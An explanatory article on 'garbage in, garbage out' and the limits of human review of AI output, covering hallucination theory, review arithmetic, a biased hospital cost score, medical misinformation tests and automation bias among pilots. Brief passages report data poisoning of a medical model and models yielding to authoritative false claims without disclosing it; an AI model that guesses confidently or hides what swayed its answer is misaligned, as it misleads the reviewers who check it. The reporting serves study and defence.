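# Garbage in, garbage out and the limits of human review of AI output in professional work

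## What garbage in, garbage out means, and what a human check can add

"Garbage in, garbage out" (GIGO) is the principle that faulty input to a computer system produces faulty output. Programmers have used the phrase since at least 1957. In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), it now covers more, because an AI system's input includes the data it learned from as well as what a user types into it. Hospitals, law firms, software companies and armies that use AI mostly address the risk of faulty output by having a person (the reviewer) check it, which is called human oversight. How much protection a reviewer gives is an empirical question that depends on how many errors the AI makes, including errors on good input, and how many of them the reviewer notices.

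### History of the phrase

The idea is older than the electronic computer. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical calculating engines, recalled in 1864 that one member of each House of Parliament had asked him whether "the right answers" would come out of the machine if he put in wrong figures. Babbage could not understand "the kind of confusion of ideas that could provoke such a question". Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?* traces the idea behind GIGO to this reply.

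Babbage planned a guard against one sort of wrong input. When his projected Analytical Engine needed a logarithm, it would stop and ring a bell, and an attendant would fetch a punched card carrying the number and its logarithm. The engine would subtract the number on the card from the number whose logarithm it needed. If the result was not zero, the card was wrong, and the engine would ring a louder bell. This check would have caught an attendant's mistake in choosing a card, but not a wrong logarithm on the right card. To prevent that second error, Babbage relied on the engine having computed and punched the cards itself.

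Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) gives the earliest known use of the phrase as a 10 November 1957 article in *The Hammond Times*, an Indiana newspaper, about the mathematicians who operated the US Army's computers. William Mellin, an Army programmer, explained in the article that a sloppily programmed problem gets an equally incorrect answer because the machine "can't think for itself". The garbage in Mellin's explanation was a bad program, whereas later users of the phrase mostly meant bad data. The phrase appears where the article describes "debugging", when the programmer looked at the results and decided whether to correct the problem and run it again, so even this early use involved a human check on the output.

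Within a few years people were arguing about who the phrase was meant to blame. In *GIGO (1961)*, Zimmer (2005) quotes Vice-Admiral John T. Hayward, who told the *Los Angeles Times* in July 1961 that a system "is only as good as the men who operate it". That December the same newspaper printed a letter from W. E. Patton, who complained that data-processing staff had coined "Gigo" to defend their position. Patton wrote that a proper system should include input, processing and output, with controls to ensure the right result. The complaint is fair, and it still applies to anyone who blames the data for an error that a better process would have stopped.

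Many books credit the phrase to George Fuechsel, an IBM instructor. Atlas Obscura traced how that happened. In a 2004 blog comment, Fuechsel wrote that he had come up with it in 1958 or 1959 while teaching customers to use the IBM 305 RAMAC computer, and ended by asking, "Did I?" An anonymous editor added the claim to Wikipedia in 2007 without the question, and another editor soon marked it as needing a citation. Three years later a printed book repeated the claim, and in 2011 Wikipedia cited that book as the source. The 1957 article predates Fuechsel's course, but Mellin did not claim to have invented the phrase. World Wide Words' *Garbage in, garbage out* suggests that the phrase was modeled on the accounting terms LIFO and FIFO (last in, first out, and first in, first out) and does not identify who coined it.

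The same source suggests, plausibly, that the phrase became popular outside computing because it reassured people who worried about automation that the new machines were dumb and needed intelligent handling. There was also the opposite worry, that people would believe whatever a computer printed. A 1969 congressional report, which the US National Library of Medicine describes, closes with the hope of curing non-professionals of the notion that GIGO really means "Garbage in, gospel out". The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, lists this second reading as a sardonic comment on excessive trust in computerised data. People who review AI output have to guard against both bad input and their own excessive trust in the output.

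### Where bad input enters an AI system

Bad input can enter through the training data, the material someone supplies at the time of use, and the documents the system retrieves. Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers employees' questions about expenses. It uses a language model, an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to write text or code on request. The training text may include a tax rule that has since changed. An employee may type the wrong travel date into the prompt. Or the assistant may retrieve a travel policy from the company's files that the finance department replaced last year. Each error gives the employee a wrong answer, and all three answers read equally well.

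A reviewer is much better placed to catch errors in some inputs than in others. They can read the prompt, and they can read the retrieved policy if the assistant shows its sources. Hardly any reviewer can inspect a language model's training data, which contains far more text than anyone could read. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that large collections of training text often contain many factual errors and that models have reproduced such errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) also lists outdated and contradictory text as possible causes of hallucination.

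### Good input, bad output

Language models can make errors even when their input is clean, so "garbage in, garbage out" is not a complete account of error. They produce hallucinations, which are plausible but false content, such as a court case that does not exist. Kalai and colleagues prove that some hallucinations would occur even if every sentence in the training data were true.

Their argument compares two tasks. One is writing a valid statement. The other is looking at a statement and judging whether it is valid, which they call the Is-It-Valid problem. For the judging task they imagine a test in which half the statements come from the error-free training distribution and half are random plausible errors. Any language model can sit this test: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold, one divided by the number of possible errors. A model that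 judges badly must then also write badly, by the inequality

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of plausible errors. For birthdays the ratio |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies at that threshold. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to match the distribution of a large body of text. δ is normally small after this stage, because if it were large, simply rescaling the probabilities could improve the fit.

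Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot tell a person's correct date of birth from a wrong one if the training text never mentions it. The model will therefore make many errors both in judging dates and in writing them. The number of facts that appear only once in the training data can be used to estimate how many are missing. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong after pretraining. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier form of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They also noted that the theory gives no statistical reason for a model to invent things that tend to appear many times in the training text, such as references to books and articles, although models have been notorious for inventing them.

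Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model from a Chinese company, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The prompt contained everything necessary, but the model handled text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company, spelled the word out before answering and got it right. A model may also fail to use facts it has. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* sets up cases in which models take a shortcut to a wrong answer, although separate questions show that they have the relevant facts. It also cites earlier research in which models relied on whether a claim had appeared in their training text instead of on the premise they were given. Supplying a better document may therefore not fix such errors.

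None of this makes hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed database of answers, and "I don't know" for everything else, would never hallucinate. They argue that finished models still do because of how developers grade them. Of ten prominent benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that abstains when uncertain. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right. A reviewer who sees "I don't know" knows where to look, but has to search for a confident guess among the correct answers.

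How difficult a person finds a task is an unreliable guide to where an AI has gone wrong, so a reviewer cannot simply concentrate on the hard cases. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes the abilities of leading systems as "jagged" because in February 2026 they could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but still failed at some tasks that look simpler, such as counting the objects in a picture.

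### Bad input, good output

The slogan can also be too pessimistic. After pretraining, developers train a model further to improve its answers. According to Kalai and colleagues, this post-training reduces certain errors that the model picked up from its data, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, even though the original text still contains them. Random mistakes in training data can also partly cancel out, unlike mistakes that all lean the same way. At the time of use, a model may recognise a misspelt name or an impossible date and correctly work out what the user meant. But if it guesses wrong, it replaces a visible mistake in the input with an invisible one in the output.

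### How reviewers go wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output instead of seeking and weighing the evidence oneself. Researchers developed the idea largely through work in flight simulators. A clerk shows this bias by approving an invoice without opening it because the software marked it as genuine. The bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated output, as when a pharmacist dispenses the dose the software calculated although the prescription on the counter gives a different one. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a lawyer relies on software to mark the risky clauses in a contract and overlooks a penalty clause it left unmarked.

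Under-reliance is the opposite error, in which people reject or ignore a correct automated output. For example, a factory inspector might dismiss a true warning about a cracked weld because the last three warnings were false. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes the main concern of older research on automation as a trade-off between automation bias and people doing everything themselves. Efforts to reduce one tend to increase the other, and an organisation gains nothing by buying an AI system if its staff redo all of the system's work.

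The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer catches, so an editor who finds 14 of the 20 false summaries in a batch has a detection rate of 70%. Verification effort is the time and skill needed to check whether an output is correct. A paralegal can look up whether a cited case exists in a minute or two, but somebody has to read a long contract to be sure that a summary of it leaves out nothing important.

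A reviewer's detection rate can vary with the conditions of the review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI as a signal detection task, in which the reviewer searches for cues that something is wrong, and lists conditions that interfere: a badly designed interface, too little time with the material, and insufficient attention, motivation or training. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports inconsistent benefits from training reviewers and from showing them how confident the system is. One design raised accuracy on certain tasks by having the system propose a small set of possible answers and requiring the person to choose among them.

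### The arithmetic of review

Let e be the share of AI outputs that are wrong and d the reviewer's detection rate. If the reviewer correctly repairs every error caught, the residual error rate, the share of outputs still wrong after review, is

e(1 − d)

If an AI produces 1,000 documents and 50 are wrong, a reviewer who catches 70% of the errors finds 35 and leaves 15. Suppose the AI improves until only 10 are wrong, and the reviewer becomes less watchful because errors are rarer, catching only 30%. The reviewer then finds 3 and leaves 7. The AI's errors have fallen by 80%, but the errors left after review have fallen by only about half.

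The second arrangement is still safer, and would be even if the reviewer had stopped reading altogether, since 10 errors are fewer than 15. But the reviewer now contributes far less. If each document takes six minutes to check, the whole batch takes 100 hours. That is just under three hours of work for each error caught with the weaker AI, and more than 33 with the better one. A manager may reasonably wonder whether to keep paying for the review. The answer depends on how much harm the errors would do, which the formula does not include. Missing three tumours is far more serious than missing three typing mistakes.

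The formula also assumes that reviewers never introduce errors, but they sometimes make correct outputs wrong. If they do this to a share f of the correct outputs, the full rate of wrong outputs after review is e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f. Even a small f matters, because correct outputs far outnumber wrong ones. The table gives this rate for an f of 1%.

| Per 1,000 documents | Weaker AI | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
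| Wrong before review | 50 | 10 |
| Detection rate | 70% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 35 | 3 |
| Errors left | 15 | 7 |
| Correct documents wrongly changed | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Wrong after review | 24.5 | 16.9 |

Review halves the number of wrong documents with the weaker AI, but with the better AI it raises the number from 10 to about 17. Review reduces error only when e × d is larger than (1 − e) × f. To meet this condition, the reviewer must spoil fewer than about 3.7% of the correct documents with the weaker AI and fewer than about 0.3% with the better AI. The second limit is hard for a bored, tired reviewer to meet.

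Telling reviewers to be more suspicious does not solve this problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, uses a distinction from signal detection theory that also applies to people. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell flawed work from sound work, and the criterion is how much evidence of a problem the overseer requires before rejecting something. A lower criterion catches more errors but also rejects more correct work. The standard form of the theory represents flawed and sound work as two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Under that model, a reviewer who catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 1% of correct outputs can catch 90% just by being more suspicious, but will then reject about 6% of correct outputs. On the batch with 50 errors, this reviewer would miss 5 errors instead of 15 and reject about 55 sound documents. Checking those documents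 again takes time, and if the reviewer overwrites them instead, many may become new errors. Only greater sensitivity, from better evidence or more skill, lets the reviewer catch more errors while rejecting less correct work.

### A second reader

Organisations that distrust a single check often add another. If two readers each miss 20% of errors, and miss them independently, then both miss only 4% (20% of 20%), and the detection rate rises from 80% to 96%.

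The calculation fails if the second reader sees the first one's answer. Suppose that someone who sees a colleague's approval misses half of the errors that the colleague missed, instead of a fifth. The pair then misses 10% of all errors. If the second reader always defers, the pair misses the full 20%, the same as one reader working alone. Keeping the readers apart helps, but it does not guarantee independence, because some errors are harder for everybody. Suppose half the errors are easy, with each reader missing 5% of them, and half are hard, with each missing 35%. Each reader still misses 20% overall, but the two working apart together miss a little over 6%, compared with the 4% that simple multiplication gives.

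The same reasoning applies when the first reader is an AI. A reviewer who forms a judgement before seeing the AI's answer gives something close to a second opinion. If the reviewer starts from the answer and looks for reasons to object, they are like the colleague reading an approved page, and automation bias makes them more likely to agree.

A reviewer who compares an AI expenses assistant's answer with the policy it retrieved can find out whether the assistant misread the policy, but not whether the policy is current. If the finance department replaced that policy last year, the answer can match it and still be out of date. Other reviewers who use the same policy will miss the problem too, until one of them asks the finance department which version is in force.

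## Hospital software given a wrong training target or a false patient detail

Accurate data can still be the wrong data for the job. In the 2010s many American hospitals used software that scored patients by how much they needed extra care. The developer of one widely used product had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost, and the cost records were accurate. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, using data from 2013 to 2015. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

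### How cost stood in for illness

Hospitals used the score to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places were expensive, so hospitals wanted to offer them to the patients who would benefit most, and they assumed these were the patients with the greatest needs.

The software predicted each patient's total medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and detailed costs. It did not use race. The hospital ranked patients by predicted cost and automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received information about each patient and considered whether to enrol them.

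A system's training target, or label, is the quantity it learns to predict. Cost was a flawed measure of illness because Black patients received less care than equally ill White patients, so their recorded costs were lower. It looked like a sensible target because sicker people receive more care on average. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than care for White patients. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the gap was $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

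Lack of insurance cannot explain the gap, since everyone in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research on other possible causes, including barriers such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

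Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes. One sees a specialist every few months, and the other cannot get time off work and goes only when something is badly wrong. The second person has fewer claims and lower costs, so the software predicts lower costs for them next year too. The software can rank Black patients too low even without data on race, because their claims reflect the care they did not get.

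At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a ranking without this gap by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

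An auditor who compared the predictions with later bills would have found little wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The industry tested its products the same way. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it measured how accurately they predicted cost.

### What a different target changed

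Obermeyer and colleagues used the hospital's data to train three new models that differed only in their target. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third how many chronic conditions would flare up in the year. They trained the models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

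| Training target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group selected. The new group accounted for less of the hospital's spending but more of its patients' illness, which is a reasonable trade-off for a programme meant to help the sick. A hospital that mainly wanted to save money might prefer a cost target, although avoidable cost would probably work better than total cost.

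The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the model's inputs or training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

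Obermeyer and colleagues hoped the manufacturer would build such improvements into a future version. Their article did not name the product, but news reports identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth either to show that the software was not discriminatory or to stop using it.

The score is now a standard example of AI failure in health care. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, lists it among three well-documented cases and hypothesizes that staff who did not understand their systems contributed to such failures. Better understanding might have helped the software's buyers, who could have asked what it predicted. It would have helped a doctor less, because a doctor who knew that the target was cost would still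 not know which patients the software had ranked too low.

### How much the doctors corrected

Doctors could have corrected some of the bias, because the score alone did not determine who joined the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues compared this figure with simulations in which the hospital enrolled the same number of patients from each band of scores. The group would have been 18.3% Black if the hospital had chosen patients at random within each band, and 26.9% Black if it had chosen those with the most predicted chronic conditions.

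The actual decisions therefore achieved about a tenth of the change possible within the score bands, and even that could be due to chance. The people who enrolled were also no sicker overall than a random selection. They accounted for 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 3.4% under random selection and 6.4% under selection by predicted health.

These comparisons do not isolate the doctors' judgement, because enrolment also depended on which practice a patient attended, whether they lived in a nursing home, and other factors missing from the data. Still, the doctors were poorly placed to find the bias, which appears only when someone compares many patients by score, race and illness. A doctor who considers one patient at a time has no reason to find a moderate score odd. Doctors also made no enrolment decision for patients who scored below the 55th percentile.

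### Random and systematic error in training data

The gap between cost and need was a systematic error, which, unlike random error, does not cancel out as the data grows.

Suppose five people label the same X-ray, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are. All five are right about 33% of the time, exactly four about 41% and exactly three about 20%, so the majority is right about 94% of the time. With 11 labellers, the majority is right almost 99% of the time.

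Now suppose all the labellers learned from a textbook with a mistake in it, so they all mislabel the same 15% of X-rays. Their mistakes on the other 85% are independent. Each labeller is still right 80% of the time overall, but a majority vote of five is right only about 85% of the time, and a majority vote of a thousand would do no better. If the shared mistake covered every X-ray, the majority would always be wrong.

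Training the software to predict cost had the same effect as the faulty textbook. The manufacturer's national dataset contained about 75 times as many patients as the hospital study, but the bias was still there. A larger dataset or a better model would have predicted cost more accurately and reproduced the gap in care more closely.

Random error can be fairly harmless by comparison. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on handwritten digits. For every correctly labelled image, they added 100 copies with randomly chosen labels, and the classifier still recognised more than 90% of new digits. Of the 101 labels for each image, about 11 were right, about ten of them by chance, and about ten were for each of the nine wrong digits. With enough images, the classifier could learn from this small lead. If all 100 extra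 labels for every seven had been "one", it would have learned to classify sevens as ones.

Language models learn from text that contains both sorts of error. Kalai and colleagues do not formally analyze the effect of such errors because they consider it self-evident, but they expect models trained on real text to have error rates above the minimum they proved for entirely true text. By the logic of the majority vote, a slip on one web page should matter little if fifty other pages have the fact right, while a misconception that most of the pages repeat is much more dangerous.

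Even a small amount of false text can do damage if it is concentrated on one subject. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues, who put medical misinformation into 0.001% of a language model's training data. When they tried to provoke harmful answers, the model gave 4.8% more of them, although its scores on standard benchmarks did not change. NYU Langone, the medical centre that reported the work, describes these attacks as aimed at medical topics. If one passage in 100,000 is false, the false passages may still be a large share of the text about a particular drug.

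Alber and colleagues also built a filter that checked the model's answers against a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. The filter could find the problem, which had not shown up in benchmark scores, because it compared the answers with a source outside the poisoned text.

### A false detail in a patient's note

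A model can also go wrong because of a single false statement in its prompt. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, using 300 short written cases that physicians had checked. Each case contained one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. The researchers gave the cases to six language models and collected 5,400 outputs. They counted an output as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail, for example by explaining what a non-existent blood test meant.

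The models hallucinated in 50% to 82% of cases. A prompt designed to reduce hallucination lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%. The rate for the best performer, OpenAI's GPT-4o, fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the models to always give their most probable answer made no significant difference.

A warning in the prompt is easy to add and clearly worth having, but a hospital could not rely on it when false details still got through 44% of the time. Every vignette contained an invented detail, so the hallucination rates also do not measure a possible drawback of the warning, which is how often it would lead a model to question a rare but genuine finding.

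In February 2026 Omar and a partly different team published a larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. As *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes, they tested 20 models with 3.4 million prompts, using material from three sources. Two physicians added one false recommendation to each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. Physicians picked out 140 examples of misinformation from social media posts, and the team wrote simulated cases. The basic prompt asked the model to identify anything medically incorrect or fabricated.

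Even with that instruction, the models accepted about a third of the false claims. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that they accepted 46.1% of those in discharge notes and 8.9% of those from Reddit. In one discharge note, the researchers had written advice for patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms. Several models treated this as ordinary guidance, according to *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the hospital group behind the study.

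Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, concluded that for these models the truth of a claim matters less than "how it is written". The comparison between notes and posts is weak evidence for this because they contained different claims. Rumours about rectal garlic, which appeared among the posts, are easier to reject than plausible advice about milk. The tests that presented the same material with different arguments are better evidence. The models accepted more false claims when the researchers added that a senior clinician endorsed them. Acceptance fell to about one in eight when the researchers added that many people agreed.

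Larger models generally accepted fewer false claims. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted fewer than 25%. GPT-4o accepted 10.6%. One medical model accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything.

### Tests on newer models

The models in those two studies were already old by late 2026. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, tested GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, and two models whose full reasoning researchers can read. They added one sentence after the answer options in 8,627 multiple-choice medical questions. One version of the sentence gave invented clinical evidence for a wrong option, and another only asserted that the wrong option was correct.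 The table shows how often each model chose that option.

| Model | After invented evidence | After a bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |

The models rarely chose these options when the researchers added nothing. GPT-5.4 was much harder to mislead with invented evidence than the smallest model, but an unsupported claim still led it to the wrong option about half the time.

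GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 71 percentage points more often when a false assertion was attributed to an authority, but only 4 points more often when the same kind of assertion was attributed to the patient. This offers some protection against patients' mistakes, but it makes errors in official records more dangerous. Linzmayer and Elhadad note that doctors sometimes copy a wrong diagnosis from one progress note to the next until it reads as confirmed history. A model with this tendency might also ignore a patient who correctly says the record is wrong.

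A reviewer who reads only the final answer often cannot tell that a false sentence influenced it. On a subset of 1,153 questions, 87% of GPT-5.4's answers did not mention the bare assertion, and 61% of those answers chose the wrong option. Linzmayer and Elhadad also tested whether another language model could detect the misled decisions. When it could read an open model's reasoning and had guidance on what to look for, it caught 78% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. From final answers alone, it caught at most 32%. Detection is harder for doctors who use the leading commercial models, because the developers withhold the full reasoning.

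Hospitals could also try to protect patients by having an AI check the notes before anyone uses them. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of notes, one with an error and one with the error corrected. On its main measure, 13 of the 15 scored below 25%. Models often quoted the faulty sentence as evidence but then reported an error in the corrected note as well, so a reviewer could not use those warnings to tell which note was wrong.

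Asking a second company's model does not help much either, because the models' errors, like those of two human readers, are not independent. *ClinEdge* (2026), a benchmark of real cases, found that leading models followed a wrong patient history even when the X-ray or other film contradicted it. All the models got the same third of the cases wrong, and their wrong answers were fluent and confident. The benchmark deliberately collects unusually difficult cases, so this is not an estimate of how often AI fails in ordinary practice.

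*ClinEdge* also found that a model can choose the right option for the wrong reasons. In one part of the benchmark, the models chose the correct option every time, but only 57% of their answers also met experts' standards for reasoning and image reading. A reviewer who checks only the final choice would miss the problems in the other 43%.

### Patients who leave things out

People who use medical chatbots at home often give them too little or incorrect information. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on this at the University of Oxford, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some used one of three language models, and others used whatever method they would normally use at home.

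When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the comparison group. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) summarised this result as no better than a standard internet search. In about half of a small sample of conversations, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information. Participants also failed to take up correct suggestions that the models made.

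The way a patient speaks can also affect accuracy. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) retold the same medical cases in patients' own voices and found that the accuracy of 12 openly available models fell by about ten percentage points. Having the model rewrite the patient's account as a clinical summary before answering halved the loss, but the summaries contained invented details in a substantial share of cases. The models had at most 24 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for the strongest commercial systems.

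*DynamicDx* (2026) tested models on patient histories that contained false answers. The researchers kept each patient's video the same but reversed some of the patient's answers, so that "yes" became "no". When they reversed 80% of the answers, every model made fewer correct diagnoses, and ordering more tests did not make up for the loss, even though the test results were accurate. Few real patients are wrong about 80% of their history. The design also prevented the models from asking follow-up questions, which is how doctors usually discover inconsistencies in a history.

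Developers can encourage models to ask such questions. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a prompt that tells a model to ask for missing information that could change the answer, to check the request for mistaken premises, and not to invent facts about the patient. All four models tested scored higher on a professional health benchmark with this prompt than without it, even after the researchers adjusted for answer length.

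### Transcripts of things nobody said

Speech recognition software can put false details into a medical record even when the doctor and patient both speak accurately. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran more than 13,000 short recordings through OpenAI's Whisper model. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Roughly 38% of these invented passages were harmful, for instance because they described violence. They were especially common in recordings with long silences, so people who pause often, such as those with the language disorder aphasia, face a higher risk.

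A consultation is much longer than one of these recordings. If it were as long as 60 of them, and each had an independent 1% chance of containing an invented passage, the chance of at least one in the consultation would be about 45%. The real figure could be higher or lower, because companies adapt the software for medical use.

Models that read images also invent entries. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested models on prescriptions from Indian outpatient clinics. GPT-5.6 invented an average of 2.95 entries per run and Claude Opus 5 invented 3.69. For both models, about one invented entry per run concerned medication. A pharmacist could catch these by comparing the output with the prescription, if the prescription was legible.

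Audio takes longer to check, and many products add another step by turning the transcript into a medical note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) includes instructions for an AI to compare such a note with the transcript and flag a symptom that the note reports but the patient denied, or an uncle's illness that the note attributes to the father. But if the transcription software invented a sentence and the note repeats it, this comparison won't catch the error, because the note matches the transcript.

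In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians were using a transcription tool from the company Nabla that relied on Whisper. The tool deleted the original audio, for what the company called data safety reasons. A doctor who doubted a sentence in the transcript therefore couldn't settle the question by listening to the recording, and could only rely on their own memory of the visit or ask the patient.

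## Flight simulator experiments that defined automation bias

In simulator experiments in the 1990s, nearly all the airline pilots acted on a false computer warning, even though the evidence against it was on the panel in front of them. The psychologists who ran the experiments named this problem automation bias. The pilots could have checked the warning, unlike a doctor whose transcription tool has deleted the recording.

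### From flying to monitoring

Pilots faced this problem early because computers took over much of their work decades before software could draft a medical note. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) traces the change. Early airmail pilots depended on what they could see, so they followed railway tracks and avoided cloud and darkness. Later aircraft had autopilots, better instruments and eventually flight computers. In a modern "glass cockpit", where screens have replaced most dials, pilots can program a route and reach the destination without looking outside. They spend most of their time setting up the systems and checking that the displays agree.

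Pilots can still enter the wrong instruction. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 flew into a mountainside several miles short of Strasbourg airport. According to an account that Mosier quotes, the pilots probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. They had left the system in a different mode, where the same digits meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft descended at almost exactly that rate. The two settings looked much alike on the panel.

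### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had already explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why monitoring is a bad job to give people. She wrote mainly about industrial plants but took some examples from flight decks. She argued that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not automate. Those tasks are usually watching the system and taking over when something goes wrong.

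Taking over from a machine requires skill, which fades without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching the machine may no longer be good at doing its job. Operators also need to know what the process is doing at that moment. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it, but someone who must take over in an emergency does not have that time. The job is also harder than usual, because something has probably gone wrong. Bainbridge suspected that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

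Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also argues that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task" when a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, since the operator is then unable to judge whether each decision is right.

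Her remedies included some manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely intervene. She inferred much of this from earlier studies. The experiments of the 1990s tested her claims about monitoring, and evidence on fading skill has come more recently from endoscopists who work with AI.

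### The false engine-fire warning

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reports an experiment in which professional glass-cockpit pilots flew simulated flights with automation that sometimes failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes such trials, on a route from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

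Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer. By their own standard, the shutdown was a commission error, although shutting down an engine that may be on fire can be a sensible precaution.

Some pilots also remembered several indicators confirming the fire that had never been there, and used them to justify the shutdown. Mosier calls this phantom memory and attributes it to people's tendency to see what they expect, which experience may strengthen. Because the pilots gave their accounts afterwards, it is hard to tell whether they misread the panel at the time or filled in the memory later. Either way, a reviewer's sincere statement that they checked the evidence is weak proof that they did.

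### Students with and without an aid

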